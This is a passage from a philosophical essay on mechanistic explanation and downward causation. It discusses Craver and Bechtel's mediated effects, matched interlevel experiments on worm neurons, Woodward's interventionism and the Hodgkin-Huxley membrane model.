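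The remainder in such a case is explanatory, which does not imply an extra cause. Craver and Bechtel can accept this, since they say that the relation between levels is explanatory and that their analysis does not make it unimportant. A follower of Woodward might object that explanation and causation are not so easy to separate. If glucose use depends on whether Hal plays and not on which stroke he plays first, then his playing is a good candidate for a cause. To answer this, Craver and Bechtel must rely on their requirement that a cause be distinct from its effect.

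Krickel also objects that, on Craver and Bechtel's account, it is literally false that Hal's playing tennis caused his cells to use more glucose, even though scientists and everyone else make claims like this all the time. Craver and Bechtel consider such claims harmless shorthand as long as they can be translated. The objection does count against their view, but only modestly, because the translation preserves the information that a physiologist would want.

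The translation also depends on two assumptions that Craver and Bechtel state but do not defend: that higher-level causes exist and that lower-level mechanisms fully explain them. The first assumption matters in the cases of Ignatius and the sled, where a person moves a cart and a social event affects a boy, but not in Hal's case, where every arrow connects components. Someone who believed that whole organisms never cause anything could fully accept the translation of Hal's case, so that translation does not support the view that his playing tennis, as such, has effects.

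### Whether causation at two levels is really one

Fazekas and Kertész (2011), in *Causation at different levels*, argue that mechanistic explanation is committed to identifying higher-level causal connections with lower-level ones. A mechanistic explanation succeeds only if the whole does exactly what its parts do when organised in the right way.

Suppose Hal's serve makes his opponent lunge. At the level of the players, a single causal arrow runs from the serve to the lunge. At a lower level, a long causal chain runs from Hal's muscles to the racket and the ball, and then, through light, to the opponent's retinas, nerves and muscles. If the first part of the chain is the serve and the last part is the lunge, the arrow and the chain represent the same causal process, the chain in more detail.

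Fazekas and Kertész conclude that mechanistic explanation preserves the autonomy of higher levels no better than standard reductive accounts do, and that at best it shows that downward causation does not exist. Craver and Bechtel agree that, strictly speaking, no cause runs downward. The two pairs disagree about whether the causes that Craver and Bechtel place at different levels are distinct.

One of Bechtel's two main reasons for thinking that higher levels have causal powers of their own concerned context. He argued that mechanistic levels exist only inside a given mechanism, so the lower level does not include whatever acts on the mechanism from outside, and such influences must have higher-level causes. Fazekas and Kertész reply in a later paper, *Are higher mechanistic levels causally autonomous?*, that the lower level can be extended. If two things interact, the mechanisms inside them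 must interact too, because those mechanisms produce everything the two things do. If causes and effects must also share a level, the parts of both mechanisms are at the same level. The description of Hal's muscle cells can therefore extend to the parts of the racket and the ball.

Bechtel's other reason was that the same parts could be organised in different ways, and he held that the whole imposes the arrangement on them. Fazekas and Kertész reply that a lower-level description has to include how the parts are arranged and how they interact, since these determine what the mechanism does. Researchers also discover the arrangement by studying the parts. Their reply seems right, because a description of muscle cells that left out how their molecules interact would not explain why the cells use glucose at all.

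In 2017 Bechtel replied that his critics put all activity at a single lowest level and leave higher levels with no effects of their own. He also admitted that he and Craver had not made clear how higher levels help produce effects below them, and he turned to the idea that wholes constrain their parts. Fazekas and Kertész say that he misdescribes their view. They hold that each whole is identical with a particular organised set of parts, so it exists and has all the causal powers of that set, but no others. They also accept that some generalisations can come only from higher-level descriptions.

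This is a claim about particular cases. Molina Marchese (2026), in *The Reductive Roots of Mechanistic Explanations*, makes the stronger claim that mechanists are committed to identities between types, so that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. On this view, mechanistic explanation is still reductive when it combines causation within levels with constitution between them. Tennis is a poor fit for identities between types, because the starts of different matches need not all share one pattern of nerve signals. Fazekas and Kertész need only the weaker claim that each start is identical with the particular activities that occurred in it, which could still be true.

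In *Flat Mechanisms*, Fazekas goes further and drops the higher level, arguing that wholes are modules within the same network of interacting units as their parts. Craver and Bechtel's constitutive claims would then no longer link one level to another. But if a module contains its units, it is still odd to say that it causes changes in them.

If Fazekas and Kertész are right about identity, the claim about Hal may not need translating. Suppose the first second of his playing is identical with the organised activity of his components during that second. If that activity caused later glucose use, so did the first second of his playing. The claim would be literally true, as Krickel wants, but the cause would be nothing over and above the components.

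Whether this follows depends on what constitution is. Kistler, in *Mechanisms and Downward Causation*, accepts that interlevel claims have a causal and a non-causal part, but denies that constitution is identity. Craver and Bechtel's wording is unclear. They write that a change in the whole "just is" a change in one or more components, but in the next sentence that activity at the junctions constitutes only part of Hal's playing. If that activity is only part of his playing, showing that it caused his cells to use more glucose does not yet show that his playing did.

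## What a top-down experiment actually manipulates

Craver and Bechtel translate the worm case into a causal claim and a constitutive one. An experimenter can check the causal claim by tapping the worm and recording from ALML. It is harder to say what experiment, if any, could support the constitutive claim that the firing is part of backing away.

Craver's first answer was mutual manipulability, the two-way test from his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, which also required X to be a part of the whole S. The top-down half requires that changing the whole's behaviour, ψ, changes the part's activity, φ. Craver stated this requirement in terms of ideal interventions, which meet Woodward's conditions. When such an intervention sets ψ to ψ₁, φ takes the value g(ψ₁), where the function g gives the value of φ for each value of ψ.

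Critics reply that nobody can intervene in this way. An ideal intervention on ψ with respect to φ must affect φ only through ψ. But a whole cannot behave differently unless some of its parts do, so anything that makes the worm back away also changes some of its neurons or muscles. Baumgartner and Gebharter considered three possibilities: the intervention changes ψ, which then changes φ; it changes φ, which then changes ψ; or it changes each separately. The first two require causation between a whole and its own part, which is how Romero's triad arises, and the third violates the requirement that the intervention affect φ only through ψ. Woodward later relaxed his conditions to allow for such cases, but Craver and his co-authors responded differently.

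### Intervening at the start of a process

In 2021 Craver and colleagues gave up the assumption that experimenters intervene on ψ with respect to φ. If ψ-ing is a process that runs from ψin to ψout, an experimenter can intervene at one stage of it and measure at another. In a top-down experiment the intervention is on ψin. This gives a fourth arrangement, which the critics had not considered:

intervention → tap on the head (ψin) → … → ALML fires (φ) → … → backward movement (ψout)

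Every arrow links two events that do not overlap, so Woodward's original conditions can remain unchanged. Craver partly anticipated this idea in 2007, when he wrote that one intervenes on a whole's behaviour by providing the conditions under which that behaviour regularly occurs.

The revised test, matched interlevel experiments, has four conditions. For the worm they come to this:

- CR1i (inhibition): with ALML silenced, a tap does not make the worm back away, or makes it do so differently.
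- CR1e (excitation): stimulating ALML makes the worm back away.
- CR2* (top-down): when a tap makes the worm back away, ALML fires.
- Matching: ALML's firing is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in the bottom-up and top-down experiments.

Scientists often describe top-down experiments as merely correlational, because they show only that a part is active while the whole is doing something. Craver and colleagues call this a half-truth. For example, when an experimenter taps a worm and records a neuron's activity, the tap is an intervention. The experiment therefore tests whether the tap activates the neuron on occasions when it also makes the worm back away.

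The Matching condition guards against combining experiments that involve different kinds of activity, or ranges of the same activity that don't overlap enough. For example, a tap might make a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, while an experimenter makes the worm turn by driving the same neuron at a steady 80 spikes per second. Both could be called "activating" the neuron, but they are different activities, and neither experiment shows that the bursts help the worm to turn. Ranges can also differ. Brushing a worm's head with a hair makes the neuron ALML fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill ALML, but no amount of brushing will. Craver and his co-authors admit that Matching is vague, since they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind or when their ranges overlap enough.

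They offer the four conditions only as sufficient. A person's two kidneys both regulate the concentration of the blood, but if a surgeon removes one, the other compensates and the concentration hardly changes. CR1i therefore fails for a kidney that is plainly a component.

### Betweenness and mediation

The four conditions describe evidence for constitutive relevance. Craver and colleagues add the thesis that "constitutive relevance is causal betweenness". On this view, ψin helps cause a component's activity, which in turn helps cause ψout.

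Hans Reichenbach defined betweenness by probabilities in 1956. Roughly, B lies between A and C if P(C | B) is greater than P(C | A) and A makes no further difference to the probability of C once B has occurred, so that P(C | A and B) = P(C | B). Salmon objected that some intermediate causes make their effects less likely. For example, a football may go into the goal off the referee's head, although hitting the referee made a goal less likely. Craver and his co-authors therefore require a continuous process in which A contributes to producing B and B to producing C. They leave open what production consists in.

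They also note that betweenness, so understood, is a kind of mediation, which statisticians already know how to measure. Mediation analysis divides the effect of one variable on another into a part that passes through a third variable, the mediator, and a part that does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ALML fires in 90 per cent of trials with a tap and 10 per cent of trials without one, and that the probability of the worm's backing away is as follows:

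| | ALML silent | ALML fires |
|---|---|---|
| No tap | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Tap | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With a tap, the worm backs away with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Without one, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15. The total effect of the tap is the difference, 0.60.

If nobody tapped the worm but ALML fired as often as it does after a tap, the worm would back away with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. That is 0.40 more than without a tap, so 0.40 of the total effect of 0.60 passes through ALML. The remaining 0.20 takes other routes, for instance through other touch neurons. This calculation assumes that no other factor influences both the firing and the movement.

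Each of the three experiments supplies some of these numbers. The top-down experiment shows how much more often ALML fires after a tap. The excitatory experiment gives the 0.6 in the top row, and the inhibitory experiment gives the 0.3 in the bottom row. The calculation has variables for the tap, the neuron and the movement, but none for the backing away as a whole.

### Changing an input and changing a relation

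Baumgartner and Casini (2025) start from that omission in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. They take the phenomenon, on the new account, to be the relation between input and output, that is, how the output depends on the input. In the example above, the relation is that the worm backs away with probability 0.75 if someone taps it and 0.15 if nobody does. Tapping a worm changes the input, and usually the output, but not these probabilities. No top-down experiment of the kind in CR2* changes the relation itself, which would require something like rewiring the worm's brain so that the same tap had a different effect.

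Craver and colleagues could answer that ψ-ing is a process that takes place on particular occasions, and that a tap does bring one about. Their text supports reading ψ-ing either as an input-output relationship or as a process, and the process reading is closer to what a physiologist would mean by "the worm backed away". But ALML's firing is part of what the tap brings about, so the tap does not intervene on the process with respect to that part. On either reading, the experimenter has manipulated an input and recorded one of its effects.

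Rewiring a worm would not help a defender of downward causation either. Rewiring changes the connections between the worm's neurons, so the change in the input-output relation results from a change in the parts. Downward causation would require a change in the whole to cause a change in the parts.

Baumgartner and Casini also conclude that the new test abandons constitution as a distinct relation. Mutual manipulability described a two-way dependence between a whole and its part, whereas the new test describes a one-way dependence, from tap to neuron to movement, among events none of which contains another. Looking for components becomes looking for the causal structure between an input and an output, and constitutive explanation becomes a kind of causal explanation.

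The other conclusion is that the test can no longer exclude anything. Blood flow in the brain changes when people perform cognitive tasks. In 2007 Craver denied that this change was a component in the performance, arguing that people could still do the task if the change were prevented. Under the new test, failing a condition doesn't show that something isn't a component, since a kidney fails one too. This matters in the debate over whether a person's mind can extend beyond the body. Some supporters of that idea have used matched interlevel experiments to argue that external devices are components in a person's thinking. Baumgartner and Casini point out that a test that can identify components but never rule anything out is bound to favour that side.

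Craver and his co-authors deny that the 2007 test fully separated components from everything else. As they read it, an activity is a component if both the top-down and the bottom-up manipulations succeed, and irrelevant if neither does. If only one succeeds, the test doesn't settle whether the activity is a component. The test still includes a condition for ruling activities out, which the 2021 conditions lack.

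### How something can lie between a tap and a movement

Baumgartner and Casini also object that "causally between" has no settled meaning. If it means only that φ lies on a causal path from ψin to ψout, two experiments would be enough to establish it, and the test would not need Matching. The top-down experiment shows that the tap affects the neuron, and either bottom-up experiment shows that the neuron affects the movement.

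But a path from input to output can exist even if changing the input never changes the output. Finasteride lowers testosterone, and testosterone below a certain threshold makes hair grow. If the drug cannot push testosterone below that threshold, taking it will not make hair grow, even though both causal links are real. Matching seems designed to exclude cases like this. So Craver and his co-authors may mean something stronger, that in at least one situation a change in the input must change φ, and that same change in φ must change the output.

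Baumgartner and Casini construct a system that passes all four conditions and has no such situation. It has an input, an output and two things that might lie between them, φ and ω, each of which is either on or off. There is also a background variable with three possible states, which the input does not affect. In every state ω is on exactly when the input is on. The rest depends on the background:

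| Background state | φ is on | The output is on | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | when φ and ω are both on | CR1i |
| 2 | only if an experimenter forces it on | when φ is on | CR1e |
| 3 | when the input is on | when ω is on | CR2* |

In state 1, switching on the input switches on the output, and forcing φ off switches the output off again, so CR1i holds. In state 2, forcing φ on switches on the output, so CR1e holds. In state 3, switching on the input switches on both φ and the output, so CR2* holds. The values of φ also match. The system therefore satisfies the whole test, and φ should count as a component. But the input never affects the output through φ, because the input affects φ only in state 3, and φ affects the output only in states 1 and 2.

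What Woodward calls a test of contributing causation gives the right answer. The experimenter keeps the background stable and holds ω at its previous value, then changes the input and watches the output. The output does not change in any of the three states, so φ transmits nothing. If the experimenter holds φ fixed instead, changing the input changes the output in state 3, because the input's influence travels through ω.

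The example works only because each experiment takes place against a different background. No single state satisfies all three experimental conditions. In state 1, for instance, φ is already on, and the output stays off until the input comes on, so CR1e fails. The obvious fix is to require the same background in all three experiments. Craver's 2007 conditions included a similar requirement by referring to "the conditions relevant to the request for explanation", but the 2021 conditions drop the phrase. It is worth restoring because researchers who immobilise worms to record from their neurons, and let other worms move freely to observe their reversals, are already running the two halves of the test against different backgrounds.

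A problem that is harder to repair is that the test excludes some parts a mechanism needs. Craver and colleagues count a bicycle's bottom bracket, the part of the frame that holds the spindle on which the pedal cranks turn, as a component in the process that turns pedalling into forward motion, because the bicycle will not go without it. They concede that it cannot pass their test, since changing the bracket's shape cannot drive a bicycle along a flat road. They think every mechanism has parts like this. ALML, for example, has to exist before a tap can make it fire, and the tap does not create it.

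Baumgartner and Casini reply that such a part is not a causal intermediary. Pedalling turns the spindle but does not change the bracket. The bracket is a standing condition, like the oxygen that lets a burning match start a forest fire. The match and the oxygen both contribute to the fire, but the match does not cause the oxygen to be there. Likewise, pedalling and the bracket both contribute to the motion, but no causal path runs from the pedalling through the bracket.

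If the thesis were relaxed so that standing conditions counted as components too, gravity, a moderate temperature and the friction of the road would all be components in cycling. The natural way to keep the bracket and exclude the road is to require that components be parts of the bicycle. Mutual manipulability included such a condition. The 2021 account leaves it out, partly because some mechanisms, such as the erosion of a riverbank, do not belong to any definite object that does the ψ-ing.

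Baumgartner and Casini are right about this, and the best response is to bring parthood back wherever there is a definite whole, such as a bicycle or a worm. This is a problem for the thesis that constitution is nothing but betweenness, since parthood is not a causal relation. Craver and Bechtel can accept it because their translation needs a claim about parts anyway.

### Constitution without ideal interventions

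Baumgartner and Casini call their own theory No De-Coupling. The original difficulty was that nobody can change a phenomenon without changing some of its components, and on their view this is what makes them components. A set of activities that are parts of the phenomenon in space and time are its components if every cause of the phenomenon also changes at least one member of the set, if this would no longer be true with any member left out, and if it stays true however many further causes researchers discover.

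In the worm's case, researchers would try to make it back away without affecting any neuron or muscle on their list. If they kept failing, they would have evidence that the list was right, though never proof. Both kidneys count as components on this theory because each belongs to some set that meets the conditions. The bicycle's bracket does not, because pedalling changes the bicycle's motion without changing the bracket. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, describe the reasoning as an inference to the best explanation. Researchers posit constitution because it explains why nobody can break the connection between the whole and its parts.

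If the theory is correct, mediated effects have a constitutive part distinct from their causal part. A purely causal model could reproduce all the data without explaining why whatever changes the whole always changes a part. But this argument works only if the phenomenon is something other than the organised activities of its components. Craver and his co-authors hold that it "just is" those activities, as a choir's singing is just its members singing together. If so, the connection needs no special explanation.

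### Whether constitution is only mediation

In *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, Maria Şerban argues that the 2021 account turns constitution into causal mediation, and she uses experiments on the action potential to support this. She finds that the experiments that meet the four conditions establish causal mediation, and that nothing in them requires a constitutive reading. She then considers three defences: that there are two types of constitution, that constitutive claims explain something causal claims do not, and that mechanistic levels require constitutive claims. She argues that all three fail once one identifies constitution with causal betweenness. She does not think this discredits mechanistic explanation, which in her view gets its power from the sophisticated ways scientists investigate causes at many scales.

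If she is right, Craver and Bechtel's hybrid consists only of causation. Saying that ALML's firing is part of the worm's backing away would mean that the tap helps cause the firing and the firing helps cause the movement. A mechanistically mediated effect would be only a mediated effect in the statistician's sense.

Şerban's conclusion depends on treating causal betweenness and constitution as the same thing, and there are reasons to reject this. Suppose someone multiplies two large numbers with pencil and paper. The marks on the paper lie causally between the question and the answer. Whether they are part of the calculating or a tool used in it seems to be a further question, and people who agree about every cause involved still disagree about it. The bracket, conversely, appears to be a component without being causally between. If betweenness and constitution can each occur without the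 other, Şerban's argument counts against equating them, and leaves open whether mediated effects have a constitutive part.

Kistler agrees with her that the experiments directly provide only causal information, but he does not conclude that constitution is causal. He thinks the mistake is to expect an experiment to detect a constitutive relation, when researchers infer it afterwards.

Kistler also thinks that the betweenness account eliminates mechanisms. Suppose the worm's backing away is a chain of neural and muscular activities. Each of those is itself a mechanism with an input and an output, so the same analysis replaces it with a chain of molecular activities, and so on down. Only one long chain of fundamental activities remains, and "backing away" and "ALML's firing" are labels for stretches of it. He calls this nominalism about mechanisms. It conflicts with what biologists do, since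 they manipulate and measure whole worms and single neurons as well as molecules. There may also be no bottom level, and if there is one, it may belong to a fundamental physics in which talk of causes has no clear application.

The charge is overstated. Craver and colleagues do say that a process is identical with its organised stages, but this does not make the process a mere name. A symphony consists of its notes in order, yet it still exists, and people can start and stop it. Kistler does show, however, that a diagram with a single chain does not represent levels, so anyone who wants levels has to introduce them some other way.

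Kistler merges separate causal models and derives constitutive claims from what researchers know about the variables. In a top-down experiment on a worm, a researcher touches the worm's head at t₁ with an instrument about as big as the head, records from the neuron ALML with an electrode at t₂, and uses a magnifying glass to watch the worm back away at t₃. Kistler calls such techniques level-specific because each suits items of a particular kind. If the neuron is inside the worm, and its firing comes between the touch and the movement both in time and causally, the merged model may include the claim that the firing is constitutive of the backing away.

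This account supports mediated effects because it preserves both causal and constitutive claims and explains how a scientist could justify each. It also shows that the constitutive claim rests on information about place and time, which tapping and recording cannot supply. Its weak point is Kistler's description of the causal results as downward and upward influences. He assigns the tap to the level of the whole worm because the instrument is about the size of the worm's head. But ALML is not a part of the tap, and size does not determine mechanistic level. The experiment shows that an external event affects a neuron, which neither side in the dispute has doubted.

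### Inferring parts from what they would explain

Ken Aizawa doubts that scientists need experiments of this kind to find out what makes up what. *Manipulationist New Mechanism* (Aizawa 2025) proposes that they often rely on abduction, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain what they have observed. All three worm experiments can be understood this way. The hypothesis that the firing of ALML "implements" the turning, in Aizawa's terminology, explains why silencing ALML prevented the worm from turning, why stimulating ALML makes it turn, and why ALML fires when a tap makes the worm turn.

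His main evidence is that scientists confirm such hypotheses without crossing levels. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley held the voltage across the membrane of a nerve fibre at a set value and measured the current. The early current flowed inward when the surrounding fluid contained sodium, outward when they removed the sodium, and inward again when they restored it. They concluded that this current consisted of sodium ions crossing the membrane, which they could not measure directly. They had both manipulated and recorded from the fibre, so the experiment was neither top-down nor bottom-up, and the four conditions do not cover evidence of this sort.

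Even when scientists cross levels, they may not follow the conditions closely. In one of Aizawa's examples, researchers produced a sensation called flutter in monkeys by applying a vibrating probe to their skin, and found cells in the cortex that fired in time with the vibration. In a later experiment, other researchers produced flutter by electrically stimulating the same area of cortex, and the monkeys pressed a button to report how its frequency compared with that of another stimulus. But the recordings came from individual cells and the stimulation drove clusters, so it is not obvious that the two experiments satisfy Matching.

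In *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies* (2026), a comment on Kistler, Aizawa asks whether the four conditions describe how scientists actually identify components or only state what would be enough to identify one. If they describe scientific practice, Kistler can fairly object that scientists believe in whole worms as well as chains of events. If they are only sufficient conditions, what scientists believe is irrelevant, but it is unclear why a philosopher of science should be interested in them. Aizawa suggests that the most generous interpretation is that the conditions are sufficient and scientists also use them. Kistler's objection then applies again, at least to mechanisms that belong to a definite whole.

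Aizawa treats the constitutive part of a mediated effect as an explanatory hypothesis, which evidence can support even when nobody can intervene on that part. Such an inference is only as good as the hypothesis's advantage over its rivals. In the worm case, the rival hypothesis that ALML's firing is an early cause of the backward movement explains all three results just as well as the hypothesis that the firing implements the turning. We can prefer the implementation hypothesis only if we already take the turning to include what happens in the nervous system between the tap and the movement.

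The nerve fibre is different. Sodium ions carry charge, so their movement across the membrane is an electric current rather than the cause of one. Hodgkin and Huxley discovered what the current was made of. A supporter of mediation can correctly say that the change in voltage caused the ions to move, and that their movement caused the reading on the instrument, but neither statement describes that discovery.

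## Downward causation between variables that can be set independently

Hodgkin and Huxley's work on the nerve fibre is also the main example in Woodward's *Downward Causation Defended* (2021). Woodward argues that the plausible cases of downward causation in science do not involve a whole acting on its own parts, so objections to that idea do not apply to them.

On Woodward's theory, only variables can be causes and effects. A variable is something that can take different values, such as a voltage, a mass, or whether a worm is moving. Cell membranes and ion channels are things, not variables, and usually only things have parts. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, a companion chapter from 2020, Woodward concludes that a membrane cannot cause its channels to do anything, but that a variable describing the membrane may affect a variable describing a channel inside it. He calls this downward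 causation if the first variable is at a higher level than the second. He also requires that the two variables be distinct, and that the cause have the same effect however it is realised at lower levels.

### Independent fixability and conditional irrelevance

Woodward agrees that causes must be distinct from their effects, but he thinks that overlap and logical connection are poor guides to whether variables are distinct. He proposes independent fixability instead. A set of variables passes this test if interventions could give each variable any of its possible values, whatever values the others have. Combinations can count as possible even if the laws of nature prevent them, but not if logic, mathematics or the meanings of words rule them out. Nobody can say hello loudly without saying hello, so those two variables fail. Wanting a beer and drinking one pass, because people can want a beer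 without drinking it, or drink one just to be polite.

The requirement about realisation concerns the detail that a higher-level variable leaves out. A gas can have a given temperature with its molecules in any of an enormous number of arrangements. Each molecule's position and momentum take six numbers to describe, yet almost none of this detail affects the pressure once the temperature and volume are fixed. Let U be a higher-level variable, L the detailed variables beneath it, and E the effect to be explained. L is irrelevant to E conditional on U if, for every detailed state l that is compatible with U = u,

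P(E | do(U = u), do(L = l)) = P(E | do(U = u)).

Both L and U must also make a difference to E when considered separately. Woodward calls this conditional independence in the 2020 chapter and conditional irrelevance in *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*.

Conditional irrelevance depends on what one wants to explain. Temperature and pressure may be enough to explain how a gas expands, but not to explain its specific heat, which requires quantum mechanics. Woodward claims only that one may use the higher-level variable without losing anything that makes a difference to the effect, not that the higher-level explanation is better than a detailed one. In practice one may have to use the higher-level variable, since nobody can measure or calculate the paths of 10²³ molecules.

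### The membrane potential and the channels

A nerve fibre's membrane separates charge, which produces a voltage V across it called the membrane potential. This voltage affects how readily channels in the membrane open to let sodium and potassium ions through. The voltage is a property of the whole membrane, and each channel is a part of the membrane. The biologist Denis Noble describes the voltage's effect on the channels as downward causation, and Woodward agrees.

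Hodgkin and Huxley described the process with equations. In modern notation, the equation for the voltage is:

C dV/dt = I − GK n⁴(V − EK) − GNa m³h(V − ENa) − GL(V − EL)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current an experimenter supplies. The other three terms are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak. Each G is the greatest conductance a route can have, and each E is the voltage at which the current along that route reverses. The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. For the potassium gates,

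dn/dt = α(V)(1 − n) − β(V)n,

where α is the rate at which closed gates open and β is the rate at which open gates close. The equations for m and h have the same form, with different rates.

The voltage appears in the equation for the gates, and the gates appear in the equation for the voltage. This looks like a circle, but each equation gives only a rate of change. Over a short time Δt,

n(t + Δt) ≈ n(t) + [α(V(t))(1 − n(t)) − β(V(t))n(t)]Δt,

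so the voltage at t affects how far the gates are open after t, not at t. The conductances at t likewise affect the voltage after t. The current through a channel that is already open does depend on the voltage at the same moment, but that current can change the voltage only later. Kim's argument against simultaneous influence in both directions therefore does not apply.

Suppose an experimenter suddenly raises the voltage of a resting squid nerve fibre by 50 millivolts and holds it there. With the rates Hodgkin and Huxley fitted to their data, n is about 0.32 at rest and moves towards 0.86. At the moment of the change, the potassium conductance, which is proportional to n⁴, is still 1 per cent of its maximum. After 2.1 milliseconds it is 19 per cent, and it eventually reaches 54 per cent. The equations therefore represent a delay in the channels' response, although Woodward writes that the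 model does not. They leave out only any time that the rates α and β need to adjust to the new voltage. This helps Woodward's case, because the model already contains the time order that he thought one had to add.

Hodgkin and Huxley used a voltage clamp, which supplies whatever current is needed to hold the voltage V at a chosen value. In the model, this amounts to replacing the equation for V with a constant. The channels can then no longer affect the voltage, but the voltage still affects the channels. Experimenters can also change the channels while the clamp holds the voltage fixed, for example with tetrodotoxin, which blocks sodium channels. Woodward concludes that the voltage and the conductances pass the test of independent fixability. The experiments also answer the objection that causation runs only one way, because experimenters can test each direction of influence by breaking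 the other.

The voltage must also have the same effect however it is realised. Many arrangements of charge give the same membrane potential, and Woodward takes the model to imply that differences between them do not affect the channels' behaviour or the shape of the action potential. He does not deny that the voltage varies locally.

The downward step in this example is smaller than it first appears, for two reasons. First, the conductances in the equations belong to whole populations of channels, so they describe the membrane, as the voltage does. The equations describe a single channel only if we read n⁴ as the probability that a given potassium channel is open. Second, the membrane has a single voltage only because Hodgkin and Huxley ran an electrode along the inside of the fibre, which kept the voltage the same along its length. When an impulse travels down an ordinary nerve fibre, the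 voltage differs from place to place and each channel responds to the voltage at its own location, so the higher-level cause is the state of the patch of membrane around the channel, not of the whole neuron.

### What the channel's opening is a part of

Craver and Bechtel can accept every causal claim in this account. On their definition, a channel's opening is at a lower level than an activity of the membrane only if it is a component in that activity. A channel's opening is a component in the action potential, but it is not part of the membrane potential at a given moment, which is a separation of charge. So when the voltage affects the channel, a global variable is affecting a part of the membrane, and no phenomenon is affecting its own component. In their terms, the voltage at one moment opens channels a little later, and these openings help make up the action potential.

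The same reply applies to other examples of Woodward's. Plunging a red-hot sword into cold water changes the cracks and grains in its steel, but the plunge, like the tap on the worm's head, comes from outside and does not contain those changes. A monkey's rank in its troop and its serotonin level affect each other. Moving a low-ranking monkey into a troop of smaller animals should raise both, and giving it a drug that raises serotonin also raises its rank. But rank is a relation between monkeys, and a serotonin level is not a component of that relation. Large eddies in a stirred fluid pass energy to smaller ones, but the transfer takes time, so Woodward himself denies that this is a whole acting on its parts at a single moment.

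Much of the dispute is therefore about the word "level", since the two sides agree about which variables cause which. Woodward distinguishes several uses of the word. In one, a whole is at a higher level than its parts, so the membrane is above its channels. In another, variables are at the same level if they can be explained together while ignoring the detail beneath them. The voltage and the conductances arguably share a level in this sense, since the model needs both and ignores most molecular detail. For Craver and Bechtel, neither the voltage nor the conductances are above the other, because neither is a component in the other.

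Woodward and the mechanists still disagree about how to recognise constitution. Woodward objects that the voltage and the conductances pass Craver's 2007 test of mutual manipulability, since changing either changes the other and the channels are parts of the membrane. The test would then count a causal relation as constitutive. This is a good objection to the test. A mechanist can reply that having a certain voltage is not an activity with the channels' openings as parts, but that judgement about parthood does not come from the two experiments.

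Woodward also finds it hard to understand how one variable could be part of another. Krickel's picture of activities as regions of space and time helps, because an event in a channel can be part of a larger event in the membrane even if the number describing the first is not part of the number describing the second.

Whether the action potential and the opening of sodium channels pass the test of independent fixability also depends on how one defines the action potential. In an experiment called an action-potential clamp, researchers record the voltage changes of a normal action potential and then impose them on a membrane, even one in which a toxin has blocked some of the channels. If "the action potential" means only this pattern of voltage, it can occur without the sodium channels opening, so the two pass the test. If it means the membrane's producing the pattern through the flow of ions,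 the openings are part of it and the two fail. Physiologists usually mean the second when they ask for the mechanism of the action potential. Even on the first definition, only the part of the pattern that has already happened, not the complete pattern, can cause the channels to open.

### Interventions that change a whole and its parts together

The voltage clamp does not strictly meet Woodward's original conditions for an intervention. Those conditions require that an intervention on a cause not change anything that affects the outcome by another route. The membrane's voltage depends on how charge is distributed, so the clamp cannot change the voltage without moving charges, and those charges affect the channels.

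*The causal efficacy of composites* (Blanchard 2023) shows that this problem threatens all higher-level causation, including the kind that Craver and Bechtel accept. Suppose someone fires a gun at close range and the victim dies. Whether the gun fires depends on the states of the particles that make it up, and these affect the victim's body. Nobody can make the gun fire while holding the states of all its particles fixed. If an intervention on the firing had to do that, no intervention would be possible, and firing a gun could never cause a death. The same argument would apply to every object made of parts.

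The problem turns on a relation called supervenience. A variable X supervenes on a set of other variables if X cannot change unless at least one of them changes. The smallest such set is X's supervenience base. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that arguments against higher-level causes make a mistake about what an experimenter should hold fixed. In the published version of 2015 he relaxed two of his conditions on an intervention I on X with respect to Y. He described the changes in prose, and later writers, including Blanchard, set them out as numbered conditions:

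| Original condition | Relaxed condition |
|---|---|
| I3: every causal path from I to Y goes through X. | I3*: every causal path from I to Y goes through X or through something in X's supervenience base. |
| I4: I is independent of every cause of Y that lies on a path bypassing X. | I4*: the same, except for causes in X's supervenience base. |

The experimenter still has to rule out ordinary confounders, such as a second gun, but does not have to hold the state of the first gun's particles fixed. *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (Woodward 2022) defends the same view, that intervening on a higher-level variable simultaneously changes whatever realises it.

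Kistler notes that manipulating a worm's whole behaviour can count as an intervention under these conditions even though it also changes the behaviour's components. That alone does not permit a whole to cause changes in its own parts, because Woodward also requires that the cause and the effect can be set independently. If the worm's backing away includes a particular neuron's firing, the backing away cannot occur without the firing, so it is not a candidate cause of the firing.

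Blanchard objects that, under the relaxed conditions, wholes count as causes of effects that only their parts have. He imagines a court of three judges that convicts only if all three vote to convict. Voting to convict makes the first judge nervous. She does not know how the others voted or what the verdict was, so her vote causes her nervousness and the verdict does not. But the verdict supervenes on the three votes, and one way to change it is to change hers. Under the relaxed conditions, this counts as an intervention on the verdict, and since it also changes her nervousness, the verdict counts as a cause of her nervousness.

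The same situation can arise with the worm. Researchers often give neurons a dye that glows when calcium enters them. Suppose ALML glows when it fires. Changing whether the worm backs away can involve changing whether ALML fires, which in turn changes the glow. It would be wrong to conclude that backing away made the neuron glow if only the firing did.

By the standard in Woodward's 2020 chapter, a cause must have a uniform effect, so the verdict in the court example is not a cause of the first judge's nervousness. If the verdict is "not guilty", she may have voted either way, and whether she is nervous depends on how she voted. In the worm example, the firing of ALML still matters to the glow given that the worm backed away, at least if worms sometimes back away without ALML firing.

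However, Woodward allows that complete irrelevance is a limiting case, and suggests that it may be enough if the detail does not matter for most values of the variables, or for the most likely ones. Suppose the other two judges almost always vote as the first one does. Then nearly every acquittal includes her vote to acquit, and the verdict has a nearly uniform effect on her nervousness, so the relaxed requirement would again count the verdict as a cause. An experimenter can avoid this error by finding or producing cases in which the votes differ, but must then care about combinations that seldom occur naturally.

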